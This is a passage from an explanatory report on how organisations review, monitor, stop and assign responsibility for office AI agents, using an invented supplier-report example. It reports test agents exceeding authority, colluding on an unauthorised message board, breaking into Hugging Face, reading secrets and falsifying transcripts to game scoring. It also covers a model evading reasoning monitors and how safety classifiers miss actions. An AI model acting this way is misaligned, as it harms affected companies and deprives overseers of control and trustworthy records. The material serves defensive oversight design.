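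The pressure on reviewers will be greater where faster drafting leads people to ask for more documents. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that a tool cut the time for first drafts of applications to test new drugs by about 97%. The paper argues for adopting such tools, so its figure may be somewhat high. If a document used to take 30 hours to draft and three to review, a 97% cut would reduce drafting to 54 minutes. With review time unchanged, reviewing would grow from 9% of the total time to 77%.

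He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and deciding beforehand what may go through without human review. At the invented company, the clerk's hours should therefore determine how many reports the company orders. If the head of purchasing wants the supplier report every week, the company has to find more review time or accept that nobody will check some of the drafts.

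### A second model or a person

A second model can read all 12 pages and every contract in minutes, without tiring. Evidence from academic peer review suggests it can find real problems. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Of the points that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct.

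The same comparison shows why several models are a poor replacement for several people. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 20.9% of cases, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for one person and one AI reviewer. Pairing a person with an AI reviewer therefore gives almost as much variety as pairing two people, while pairing two AI reviewers gives less. Three AI reviewers together made only 46.3% of the specific criticisms that a human panel made.

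In a pilot, the AI conference AAAI added AI reviews to its human ones. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9% of the authors and committee members who responded to a survey found the AI reviews useful. But 49.4% agreed that the AI had overlooked points a person would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. The survey collected opinions, so it did not measure what share of a document's errors an AI reviewer finds.

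In DELEGATE-52, Laban and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 pairs of documents, each an original and a version that a model had edited and restored, and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how well they matched in meaning. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the scores from the specialised programs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When the two versions were of similar length, the correlation fell to 0.47. Even with the originals for comparison, GPT-5.4 tended to rate damaged documents too highly because they resembled the originals. A model asked to list every changed amount might do better than one asked for an overall rating, but a program that compares the amounts would be more reliable than either.

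A human reviewer is not automatically better than an agent. Deloitte's staff missed invented references, and many reviewers in He and colleagues' study approved changes without comment. But people can find out things that aren't in any file, and they can decide whether a complaint over €120 is worth annoying a supplier whose boxes the company needs next week.

For the supplier report, it makes sense to have a program compare all the rows and totals, and to ask a second model to list doubtful passages, each with the page and the source that seems to contradict it. About a fifth of the points on the list may be wrong if the model performs as the AI reviewers did on scientific papers, so the clerk should check them before he changes anything. He should also finish checking his own sample of invoices before he opens the list, because seeing that the model found nothing could make him less careful.

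## Monitoring running agents and stopping them

The clerk at the invented company reviews drafts only after the agents have finished them. By then, an agent may have opened personnel files or copied one supplier's prices into another's folder, and the 12-page report would show no sign of it. To catch this in time, the company needs a monitor, meaning a program, model or person that watches the run, and someone who can stop the agents.

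### What the run record must contain

A monitor can use only what the harness and the connected systems have recorded. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine recommends that logs show which agent acted, who or what started the task, what authority the agent used, which tools and resources it accessed, what it did and what changed. For riskier decisions, it recommends also recording why the system permitted the action and whether a person intervened. This list is not a tested standard, but it covers most of what a company would want to know after an agent sends a wrong email.

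A group's record also needs the messages between agents, and approvals should include the exact text that the person saw. At the invented company, the record of the email to the box maker might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | Monthly supplier report, started by the clerk at 9:00 |
| Agent | Email agent, under its own account, with the versions of its model and harness |
| Authority | May write drafts in the outbox until 18:00 the next day |
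| Message received | From the table agent at 13:52: "€120 not in order, treat as overcharge" |
| Tool call | 14:05, create a draft to the box maker demanding €120 |
| Change | Draft 17 exists, according to the outbox |
| Approval | None needed for a draft; the buyer has not yet approved sending it |

Without the message from the table agent, the email agent would seem to have invented the accusation. The entry for the change should come from the outbox, not from the agent's report. Comparing the harness's record with the mail system's log also helps. If the harness lists 29 emails and the mail system lists 30, someone should look for the email missing from the harness's record.

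The company using the agents can't rely on the model's developer to keep this record. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't reliably connect the separate requests it receives from a customer's software into one run. The company using the agents has to connect them itself, for example by giving every request in a run the same run number.

### Rules, patterns and models

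Monitors work in three main ways. Some compare each action with fixed rules, some look for unusual patterns, and some use a language model to read the record and judge whether the actions fit the assignment.

| Monitor | What it could catch in the supplier report | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | An email to an address that is not in the supplier's file | An unfounded demand sent to the right address |
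| Unusual patterns | 80 disputed invoices in a month when 30 is normal | A mistake that the agents make every month |
| Model reading the record | A demand for money although no agent opened the contract | An action that the model wrongly thinks the assignment allows |

Infosecurity Magazine recommends combining rules with pattern detection. The system should block actions that break a defined rule, while unusual applications, times, volumes or sequences should lead to an investigation or an automatic suspension. But pattern detection needs enough history to show what is normal. The invented company has only 12 supplier reports a year, so it would do better to compare individual batches of invoices than whole runs.

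Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's coding agent screens actions with fixed rules and a model. The rules allow low-risk actions, such as reading a file. The model makes a quick yes-or-no decision on everything else and blocks unclear cases. It reconsiders only the actions it blocked, this time reasoning at greater length.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second look reduced this to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of missed actions, among those that went beyond what a user had authorised, from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 9% and 30%.

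The model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Explanations could lead it to classify a dangerous action as safe, and results could contain instructions planted to mislead it. Without them, however, it can't check whether an agent looked up a job number or made it up. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. At the invented company, a model might likewise take "sort out the box maker's invoice" as permission to demand a refund.

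besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports much worse results from another test of the same system. The test covered 128 scenarios that varied in how specific the request was and how much damage the agent could do. The system missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped and blocked 19.8% of the acceptable ones. The reported counts imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the model, because the fixed rules had already allowed them. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the account is second-hand and another model made the judgements with some human checking. But a company should still test whether its own rules exempt too much, since a better model would not help with actions that never reach it.

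### What alarms cost

Suppose a large organisation has 10,000 agent runs a month, and 1% of them are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

real alarms = 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 90

false alarms = 10,000 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 495

That gives 585 alarms, of which 15% are real. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes about 98 hours. Ten harmful runs raise no alarm. Most alarms are false because harmless runs are 99 times as common as harmful ones. If the monitor caught every harmful run, the share of real alarms would rise only to 17%. If it instead wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs, the share would rise to 48% and the review would take about 32 hours.

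Published rates can look much better because they apply to single actions. Anthropic's false alarm rate of 0.4% is per tool call. In a run with 1,500 calls, that rate would produce six false alarms on average, and if they occurred independently, only about one run in 400 would have none. Anyone comparing monitors therefore needs to know whether a rate applies to single actions or to whole runs.

The organisation can use its time better by sorting alarms by possible harm, based on the classes of action in its permissions. Suppose agents can send emails, make payments or delete records in 1,000 of the runs, that these include 40 of the 100 harmful runs, and that the monitor is as accurate on these runs as on the rest.

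| Runs | Harmful runs | Alarms | Share that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with outside or irreversible actions | 40 | 84 | 43% | 14 hours |
| 9,000 others | 60 | 501 | 11% | 84 hours |

If a harmful run costs €5,000 on average in the first group and €50 in the second, the 14 hours spent reviewing the first group could prevent losses of up to €180,000, while the 84 hours spent on the second could prevent at most €2,700. The organisation might therefore review every alarm in the first group and a random tenth of those in the second, which would take about 22 hours, accepting that most of the harm in the second group would go undiscovered.

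It could also make the monitor more sensitive where mistakes are expensive. If the monitor caught 98% of harmful runs in the first group but wrongly flagged 15% of the harmless ones, review would take 31 hours instead of 14. The monitor would catch about three more harmful runs, worth €16,000, which would justify the extra 17 hours.

This works only if the organisation sorts the runs correctly and reviewers act before the harm occurs. If an alarm waits in a queue for three days, a payment can go through before anyone sees it, so the system should hold outside actions until someone has dealt with the alarm. A predictor of self-repair, such as the one by Duan and colleagues, might also shorten the queue by leaving out errors that the agents will probably fix.

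### Why a group needs watching as a group

A monitor that reads each agent's record separately may miss a serious mistake made by the group. Suppose one agent at the invented company tells the others that every charge missing from an order is an overcharge. Four agents each apply this to 100 invoices and dispute 12 or 13 amounts. No agent's total is alarming, and each is following another agent's message, but together they have disputed 50 amounts when 30 is normal. The assignment's limit of 40 mismatches would catch this only if the harness counted mismatches across the whole group.

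Delegation can also hide where an instruction came from. Anthropic notes that when one agent gives work to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if it came from the user, so everything it then does looks authorised. Claude Code's automatic mode therefore checks the instruction at handover and can block it. When the second agent finishes, the system checks that agent's full action history, in case something the agent read misled it, and adds a warning to the results if necessary.

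A group monitor has to follow every channel agents can use to reach each other. At the invented company, that includes spreadsheet comments and notes in the shared folder as well as official messages. The monitor should also count emails, disputed amounts and refused actions across the whole group, and combine related alarms. Otherwise, five reviewers might each dismiss one small oddity without learning of the other four.

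### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident shows how a large group of agents can act together while its supervisors are looking at separate warnings. It is weak evidence of how often office agents exceed their authority, because this was a security test that required the agents to find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products.

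Two researchers from METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

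Many of the agents had received impossible tasks. OpenAI's technical report says that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents used the attack mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked, while OpenAI describes it as an attempt to get solutions.

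Some agents put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the others. Someone monitoring only one such agent might think it had simply failed. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, which others passed on. The investigators chose 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with that agent.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did |
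|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training left notes for each other in a shared service, and some gained internet access | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity | Staff traced it to a security test and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | The shared service failed, which led to another alarm | Staff found that agents had administrator access, took the service offline and revoked credentials |
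| 7–8 July | The tests resumed, and agents regained internet access the next day | OpenAI reports no intervention until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised an alarm about OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
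| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and blocked new tests |

The tools raised alarms before the attack, but people treated each alarm as a separate technical problem. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although staff had found it in June. The company acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

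The delay on 19 July was also harmful, because agents read 956 stored secrets before anyone began stopping the tests. If the invented company's agents spread their 1,500 tool calls evenly over two eight-hour days, a delay of the same length would allow about 520 more calls.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to training, testing and internal programming, and aims to cover all work in which a model uses tools. It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. The most serious alarms reach someone on duty at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that such an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also developing a way to stop tests automatically when nobody responds.

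Under this rule, the staff must justify letting the agents continue. In June, they let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. The rule would suit office work even better, because delaying a supplier report by half an hour does little harm. But the two periods together could still allow an hour of unwanted activity, or about 94 calls in the invented company's run.

OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after it knew what to look for, so the claim does not show how well the monitoring would catch a different kind of incident.

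The incident also shows why agents must not be able to change their own records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, apparently to deceive the automatic scoring. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. The two findings may concern different logs, but records held by the receiving systems would be useful either way. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events after the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

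### Monitoring written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, often called a chain of thought. A monitor that reads this reasoning may find a problem before it shows in the agent's actions. For example, the email agent might write "the contract is missing, but I will assume delivery was included" just before it drafts a normal-looking email. In OpenAI's security test, the models wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scoring system.

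A model's written reasoning gives only a partial account of why it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is less dependable for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests, it avoided detection by the monitors.

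These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they do not show that Astra evades it in ordinary work. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text. It also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol and that, in a simulation based on over 54,000 programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. If those flags depended partly on reading the reasoning, some of the decline could come from less revealing reasoning text rather than better behaviour.

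Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worry less about Astra than about the precedent its new architecture sets. They fear that other companies will develop the technique further until people can no longer read how a model reached a decision. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, has urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

A company should therefore treat suspicious reasoning as grounds for an alarm, but not take harmless reasoning as proof that a run is safe. The check in Claude Code works without the agent's reasoning, so it may still catch an agent that tries to delete a file without first revealing its intentions. Reading the reasoning can add evidence when each action looks normal. The company also needs to find out whether its office product provides the reasoning itself or only a summary.

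### How people supervise agents

Many systems rely on a person to approve actions or step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026, found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops or someone interrupts it.

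Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is reasonable, though experienced users may also take on harder tasks. The figures do not show whether users interrupted at the right moments. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to provide missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

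Agents also stop by themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Such questions are useful, but an agent that wrongly believes the box maker overcharged has no reason to ask about it.

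Most of these turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, so a user could stay at the screen, but nobody is likely to watch the supplier report for two days. In a separate sample of tool calls through Anthropic's programming interface, people appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Anthropic used Claude to classify the data and could not see whether someone checked the work later. Almost half the calls were for software engineering, so office work may differ.

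Only 0.8% of the calls in that sample appeared to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, a run of 1,500 calls would contain 12 irreversible actions, few enough for a person to examine each one.

Frequent requests for approval are much less effective. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for individual actions. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they consider plans more carefully or have stronger opinions about them.

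Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved commands. The researchers replaced the command in one approval request with a clearly dangerous one that could not run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

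Combining human approval with the automatic check would hardly have helped. People stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of all dangerous commands. The testers may have been less careful than employees, because they knew they were taking part in a study and had no projects of their own at stake. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was making the automatic check the default. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, finds the case against constant approvals convincing but asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

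In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this automatic check to most Claude apps as the default for new sessions on several plans, although the published data cover only Claude Code. The results do not justify letting the invented company's agents send emails freely. The buyer has about 30 emails a month to approve and a contract to check each one against, which is very different from approving 50 commands in one session. An automatic check could handle the hundreds of routine actions, leaving the buyer time for these 30 emails.

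### Stopping a run

Suppose the monitor reports at 14:00 that the agents have prepared 41 emails, one more than the assignment allows, and that several agents have adopted the same new rule on delivery charges. The person on duty can't rule out a serious mistake. The stop then has four steps:

1. **Pause the run.** The harness gives the agents no new turns and holds actions that are waiting to start. If an agent is halfway through changing a record, the harness should let it finish or note exactly where it stopped.
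2. **Withdraw credentials.** The ledger, order system and mail system block the agents' accounts and end their open sessions. This protects the company if the pause fails or an agent has started work outside the harness.
3. **Halt linked agents.** These include any agent that received messages or files from the group, shares its access or is due to continue its work. The company also has to suspend scheduled runs.
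4. **Preserve the record.** Someone copies the run record, the messages, the files and the connected systems' logs to a place that the agents cannot reach. This should happen before anyone deletes drafts or repairs the table.

If an action could do harm within seconds, such as a payment, the first two steps should happen at once. The harness can also trigger a pause automatically. Claude Code's automatic mode hands over to a person after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running where no person can respond, the session ends.

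OpenAI's response in July shows why the later steps matter. Many of its tests had shared one credential, which made it harder to separate one agent's access from another's. After revoking credentials on 5 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new tests. On 20 July, staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created. A company that blocks only the accounts it issued may therefore leave an agent with access.

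Finding all the linked agents took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work using the models in question had stopped, but they found and shut down another version on 29 July. On 19 July, agents from a different model had regained administrator access with material that the earlier agents had left behind. Agents at the invented company might similarly leave a note containing the wrong rule in the shared folder. Next month's agents could find it and repeat the mistake, even though the original group has stopped.

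Restarting agents too early can undo the work of stopping them. OpenAI preserved the affected service's storage on 5 July, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents found another way onto the internet the next day. Before the invented company restarts its agents, the clerk should therefore find out which message introduced the wrong rule and test the corrected assignment on old invoices. If the alarm was false, the run can continue from where it paused, with new credentials and a list of any emails whose status is unknown.

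The company should practise the procedure with a test mailbox and measure the time between the alarm and the last action by any agent. If stopping takes 30 minutes, the agents would make about 47 more calls at the average pace in the supplier report. The drill should include an agent that has just handed its work to another, because stopping the first agent may leave the second running.

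## Naming who answers for the work inside the organisation

The invented company can practise stopping its agents, but it also has to decide who may stop them. If the box maker receives an unfounded demand for €120, someone has to find out what went wrong, put it right and accept the consequences, though these tasks often fall to different people.

### Three meanings of accountability

Calling someone accountable can mean that they are able to explain what happened, have the authority to change it, or bear the consequences. Suppose the head of purchasing approved the use of agents, the clerk gave them the assignment, the IT team set their permissions, a buyer approved the email to the box maker, and a vendor supplied the software.

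| Person | Can explain | Can change | Bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of purchasing | Why the company uses agents and what counts as an overcharge | The assignment, and whether the agents run at all | The cost to her budget and a strained relationship with the supplier |
| Clerk | What the run record contains | The current run, but not the rules | Hours of correction |
| IT team | Which access the agents had | Permissions and enforced limits | Some repair work |
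| Buyer | What the email looked like at approval | That one email | The supplier's complaint, and probably the first reproach |
| Vendor | How the model and harness work | The software | Whatever its contract provides |

The buyer is in the worst position, because the box maker will probably complain to the buyer first, even though the buyer had no say in the assignment that led to the demand. The IT team can block the agents within a minute, but purchasing bears most of the damage.

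A good run record only helps people explain what happened. Alexander Feick of the security company eSentire says in ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability* that a company cannot defend or improve a workflow if it cannot reconstruct the chain of events. But a clerk who finds the wrong rule in the record still needs someone with the authority to change that rule.

Consequences also influence how carefully people check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and check the result. In a much simpler calculation with invented numbers, the buyer needs two minutes to check an email, 10% of the emails are wrong, and each wrong one costs the company an hour. A check that catches every error saves the company six minutes on average. If the buyer personally loses only five minutes over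 a wrong email, the same check saves the buyer half a minute. It is worth the buyer's own time only if

p × K > c

where p is the chance that the email is wrong, K is the buyer's own loss from a wrong email and c is the time the check takes. With 10% of emails wrong, K has to exceed 20 minutes. With 1% wrong, it has to exceed 200. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon reach a similar conclusion in research that Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes: the more reliable the AI, the more it can cost to motivate people to oversee it.

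The company could raise K by punishing the buyer for mistakes. It would be fairer to lower c by setting aside an hour a month for the buyer to check the 30 emails, so that this no longer competes with their other work.

### What happens when the agent becomes a colleague

Some companies give their agents names and job titles. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said that their organisation listed AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. The researchers work at Boston University and the consulting firm BCG. They then ran an experiment to find out whether the label changes how managers review the same work:

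1. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents with planted errors.
2. The instructions said that the drafts came from an AI tool the manager had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex. They described both employees as the manager's direct reports.
3. The manager could request a further review. This brought a reward if the manager had caught fewer than half the errors and a penalty if the manager had caught more.
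4. The manager divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leaders and others.

The analysis covers 813 managers. Across all of them, describing the AI as an employee instead of a tool made no statistically significant difference to how well they reviewed the documents, how often they asked for further review or how much accountability they took. Differences appeared only among managers whose organisations already had agents on their charts:

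| Measure, managers with agents on the chart | "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the review (F1) | 0.44 | −0.07, or about 16% |
| Share of errors caught | 37% | −7 points |
| Asked for further review | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 19% | +8 points |

These results are somewhat uncertain. If such managers also made up 23% of the experiment, only about 60 of them saw each label. The difference between the two kinds of organisation in the effect on accountability was significant only at the 10% level, although the evidence was stronger for accuracy and further review. Organisations that put agents on their charts may also differ from others in ways that Wiles and colleagues did not measure. They did check daily AI use, company size and whether the company was in the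 technology industry, and none of these produced the same pattern.

BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports an 18% drop in errors found and the same shifts in accountability, but doesn't mention that the effects were limited to this group. A reader could easily mistake them for average effects across all managers.

Wiles describes the requests for further review as "kicking it down the road" in HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, but they were usually the right decision under the experiment's rules, because these managers caught well under half the errors on average. The share of decisions that suited the manager's own performance rose by about 17 points. The label seems to have made the first review worse while making managers more willing to get a second one. At the invented company, only one buyer checks the emails, so there may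 be no second review to ask for.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found what looks like the opposite. In four experiments, 1,801 participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loans. One member was human, the other was either a human or an AI system, and nothing in the story showed which of them had caused the mistake. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the first member 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the other was an AI, even when they had to imagine themselves as that first member. The researchers attribute part of the effect to a belief that AI has less freedom to decide.

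Both findings can be true, because Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one, while Wiles and colleagues mainly compared an AI employee with an AI tool. A person may feel more responsible working beside an AI than beside a colleague, but less responsible than when using a tool. However, Wiles and colleagues also included a human employee, and their managers assigned themselves about 58% of the accountability with the AI employee and 56% with the human one, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap may be smaller than in Nyilasy's experiments because these managers could also give points to their team or leaders, whereas Nyilasy's participants had to divide everything between two team members. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister their experiments, and their participants faced no real consequences.

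The practical advice also conflicts. *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, limits and regular evaluation, while people stay responsible. Wiles and colleagues tested only the label and the story around it, not these practices. The invented company can therefore give its agents a written role without giving them a name. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports that one manager told the researchers that people at their organisation say "Kevin made a mistake" when an agent called Kevin gets something wrong. Saying which rule was wrong and who can change it would be more useful.

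### What workers report

The most widely quoted survey comes from Asana, which sells work management software. It surveyed 2,025 knowledge workers in the United States and Britain in August 2025, according to HR Dive. *Workers Want to Hand Over a Third of Their Jobs to AI* reports that, when asked who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake, 22% named the user, 20% the IT team and 9% the agent's creator. A third said that nobody was responsible or that they did not know.

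ITPro describes the same third as having no idea whom to contact about an AI problem. That appears to be a loose paraphrase, and the difference matters because an employee can know how to reach the help desk without knowing who answers for a wrong email. Asana (2025) also had a commercial interest in the subject, since it announced agents called AI Teammates on the day it released the survey. It advises companies to treat agents like teammates.

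Salesforce's *Three Quarters of ANZ Knowledge Workers Embrace AI Agents* reports a September 2025 YouGov survey of 2,132 workers in Australia and New Zealand. Of these workers, 38% were concerned about a lack of accountability for AI mistakes. Salesforce, which sells agents, calls this the most common concern, although its own figures put data privacy (46%) and reliability (40%) higher. Accountability concerned 59% of workers without management duties, compared with 29% of managers. Perhaps non-managers worry more because they expect to be blamed.

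Newer figures suggest that many companies have rules but do not check whether people follow them. Ethisphere, which sells ethics and compliance services, surveyed 134 senior ethics and compliance leaders in June 2026. Nearly 75% had a written policy on AI use, but only 28% monitored or audited it in any way. In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), 86% of AI users said they stay responsible for the thinking and treat AI output as a starting point. But these are self-reports to a company that sells AI, and the managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment caught fewer than half the errors whichever label they saw.

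Independent research on the question is mostly qualitative. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) describes how employees looking for human resources information moved between an AI system, older software, documents and colleagues, depending on how urgent and uncertain the matter was. The researchers argue that without clear sources and a route for difficult cases, responsibility for accuracy falls on the employee rather than the organisation that deployed the system. Their argument describes the buyer's position well, though they do not measure how often this happens.

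### Who should be the one to answer

The simplest arrangement is to make one person responsible for each agent. Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make says in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist? (part 3)* that no workflow should run without a named owner, who must be able to change or suspend it. Wiles also wants each agent to have a human owner. Employees and suppliers then know where to take a complaint, and one person has a reason to look for problems that cross departments.

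People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* argues that naming an owner is the easy part. A manager who specifies only an outcome leaves the agent to decide how to reach it, and may later be unable to defend the criterion the agent used. The head of purchasing would have this problem if she had asked only for "all overcharges". Self-organising agents may also take over each other's emails halfway through a run, so it makes more sense to name an owner for the whole assignment than for each agent.

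Donna Wilczek, who heads product and technology at Basware, thinks responsibility should follow control. In her view, whoever approves an agent's role should answer for its design, while an employee who reviews one exception should answer only for the decision they can really make. This puts pressure on the people who can prevent the next mistake. Jerry Caviston, who runs the software company Archive360, says a vendor may share responsibility for a defect, but a company cannot give an agent access to its systems and then blame the vendor. Both executives sell software to companies that would carry most of this responsibility, so they have an interest in where it falls.

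Several people control parts of the same process. The head of purchasing decides what counts as an overcharge, and the IT team decides what the agents' accounts can do. ITWeb describes how decisions get missed when the technology team assumes that the business approved the agent's behaviour, while the business assumes that the technology prevents anything inappropriate. Someone has to settle in advance who controls which part.

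Others would share responsibility among everyone involved, from the clerk who left the charge out of the order to the buyer who approved the email. If only the buyer answers for the wrong demand, nobody has much reason to correct the order. But when responsibility is shared, everyone can blame someone else. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) reports on workshops about agents that speak for managers, where one manager worried that such an agent's output might become distorted "and no one owns it". Shared responsibility works better when each person has a specific duty. The IT team can answer for whether the outbox locks approved emails, but making the team a quarter responsible for every email would mean little.

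All three arrangements can let down a reviewer who lacks the time or power to intervene. Wilczek says that employees with a long queue and little explanation will approve the work without checking it, and then take the blame. Wiles and colleagues draw on a distinction in economics between formal authority, which is the right to approve, and real authority, which comes from having the information. A buyer who sees only the text of an email has formal authority, but the agents have in effect already made the decision.

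Workplace expectations also matter. In the healthcare cases that *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes, judging and overriding the AI's suggestions was a normal part of a clinician's job, but in the management cases, workers had to justify departing from the system's recommendation. The invented company should make refusing an email as easy as approving it.

This objection is a good reason to improve the reviewer's role, but not to leave it without a named person. A reviewer's effectiveness is also easy to misjudge. Hvizdalova regards a 99% approval rate as a probable sign that the reviewer approves emails without properly checking them. But if only 1% of the emails are wrong, even a perfect reviewer who checks 30 a month has about a 40% chance of finding nothing to refuse in three months (0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.40). The company would learn more by planting errors and seeing whether the reviewer catches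 them.

The most sensible choice for the supplier report seems to be to name one owner who controls the whole process and give everyone else specific duties. The buyer should answer for an approval only if they have access to the contract, two minutes for each email and the right to refuse. Wiles and colleagues recommend an accountable owner, but they did not test whether naming one makes people check more carefully.

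### A responsibility table for the supplier report

Companies often record such duties in a RACI chart, which lists who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. Deloitte's *Decision making with AI* notes that these charts assume authority is fixed, while work with AI also needs rights to override decisions and ways to pass them to someone else. The invented company's first draft therefore includes stand-ins. The head of purchasing is the named owner.

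| Task | Who may do it | Stand-in | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign | The head of purchasing approves the assignment, and the clerk starts the run | Her deputy; a second clerk | A new definition of an overcharge needs her approval |
| Set access | The IT team | IT staff on duty | Only the access listed in the assignment |
| Approve emails | The buyer | A second buyer; otherwise the email waits | The buyer can see the invoice, order and contract, and may refuse without giving a reason |
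| Suspend | The clerk, the buyer or the IT staff on duty | Any of the others | They may act at once, but only the head of purchasing or her deputy may restart the agents |
| Correct | The clerk | A second clerk | He also looks for the same error in other invoices |
| Inform those affected | The buyer informs the supplier, and the head of purchasing informs other departments | The second buyer; her deputy | On the same working day |
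| Explain | The clerk, with logs from the IT team | A second clerk | In writing within two working days |
| Bear the cost | The purchasing budget | None | No penalty for a clerk or buyer who followed this table |

ITWeb recommends walking through a failure before deployment and asking who investigates, who authorises the remedy and who can suspend the agent. Suppose the buyer has approved the demand for €120, and at 9:10 on the third working day the box maker replies that the company had agreed to pay for delivery.

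The reply goes to the agents' mailbox, but no agent reads it because their access expired the evening before, and the table lists no one to read it. The company should therefore route all replies to the buyer and put the buyer's name and phone number in every email.

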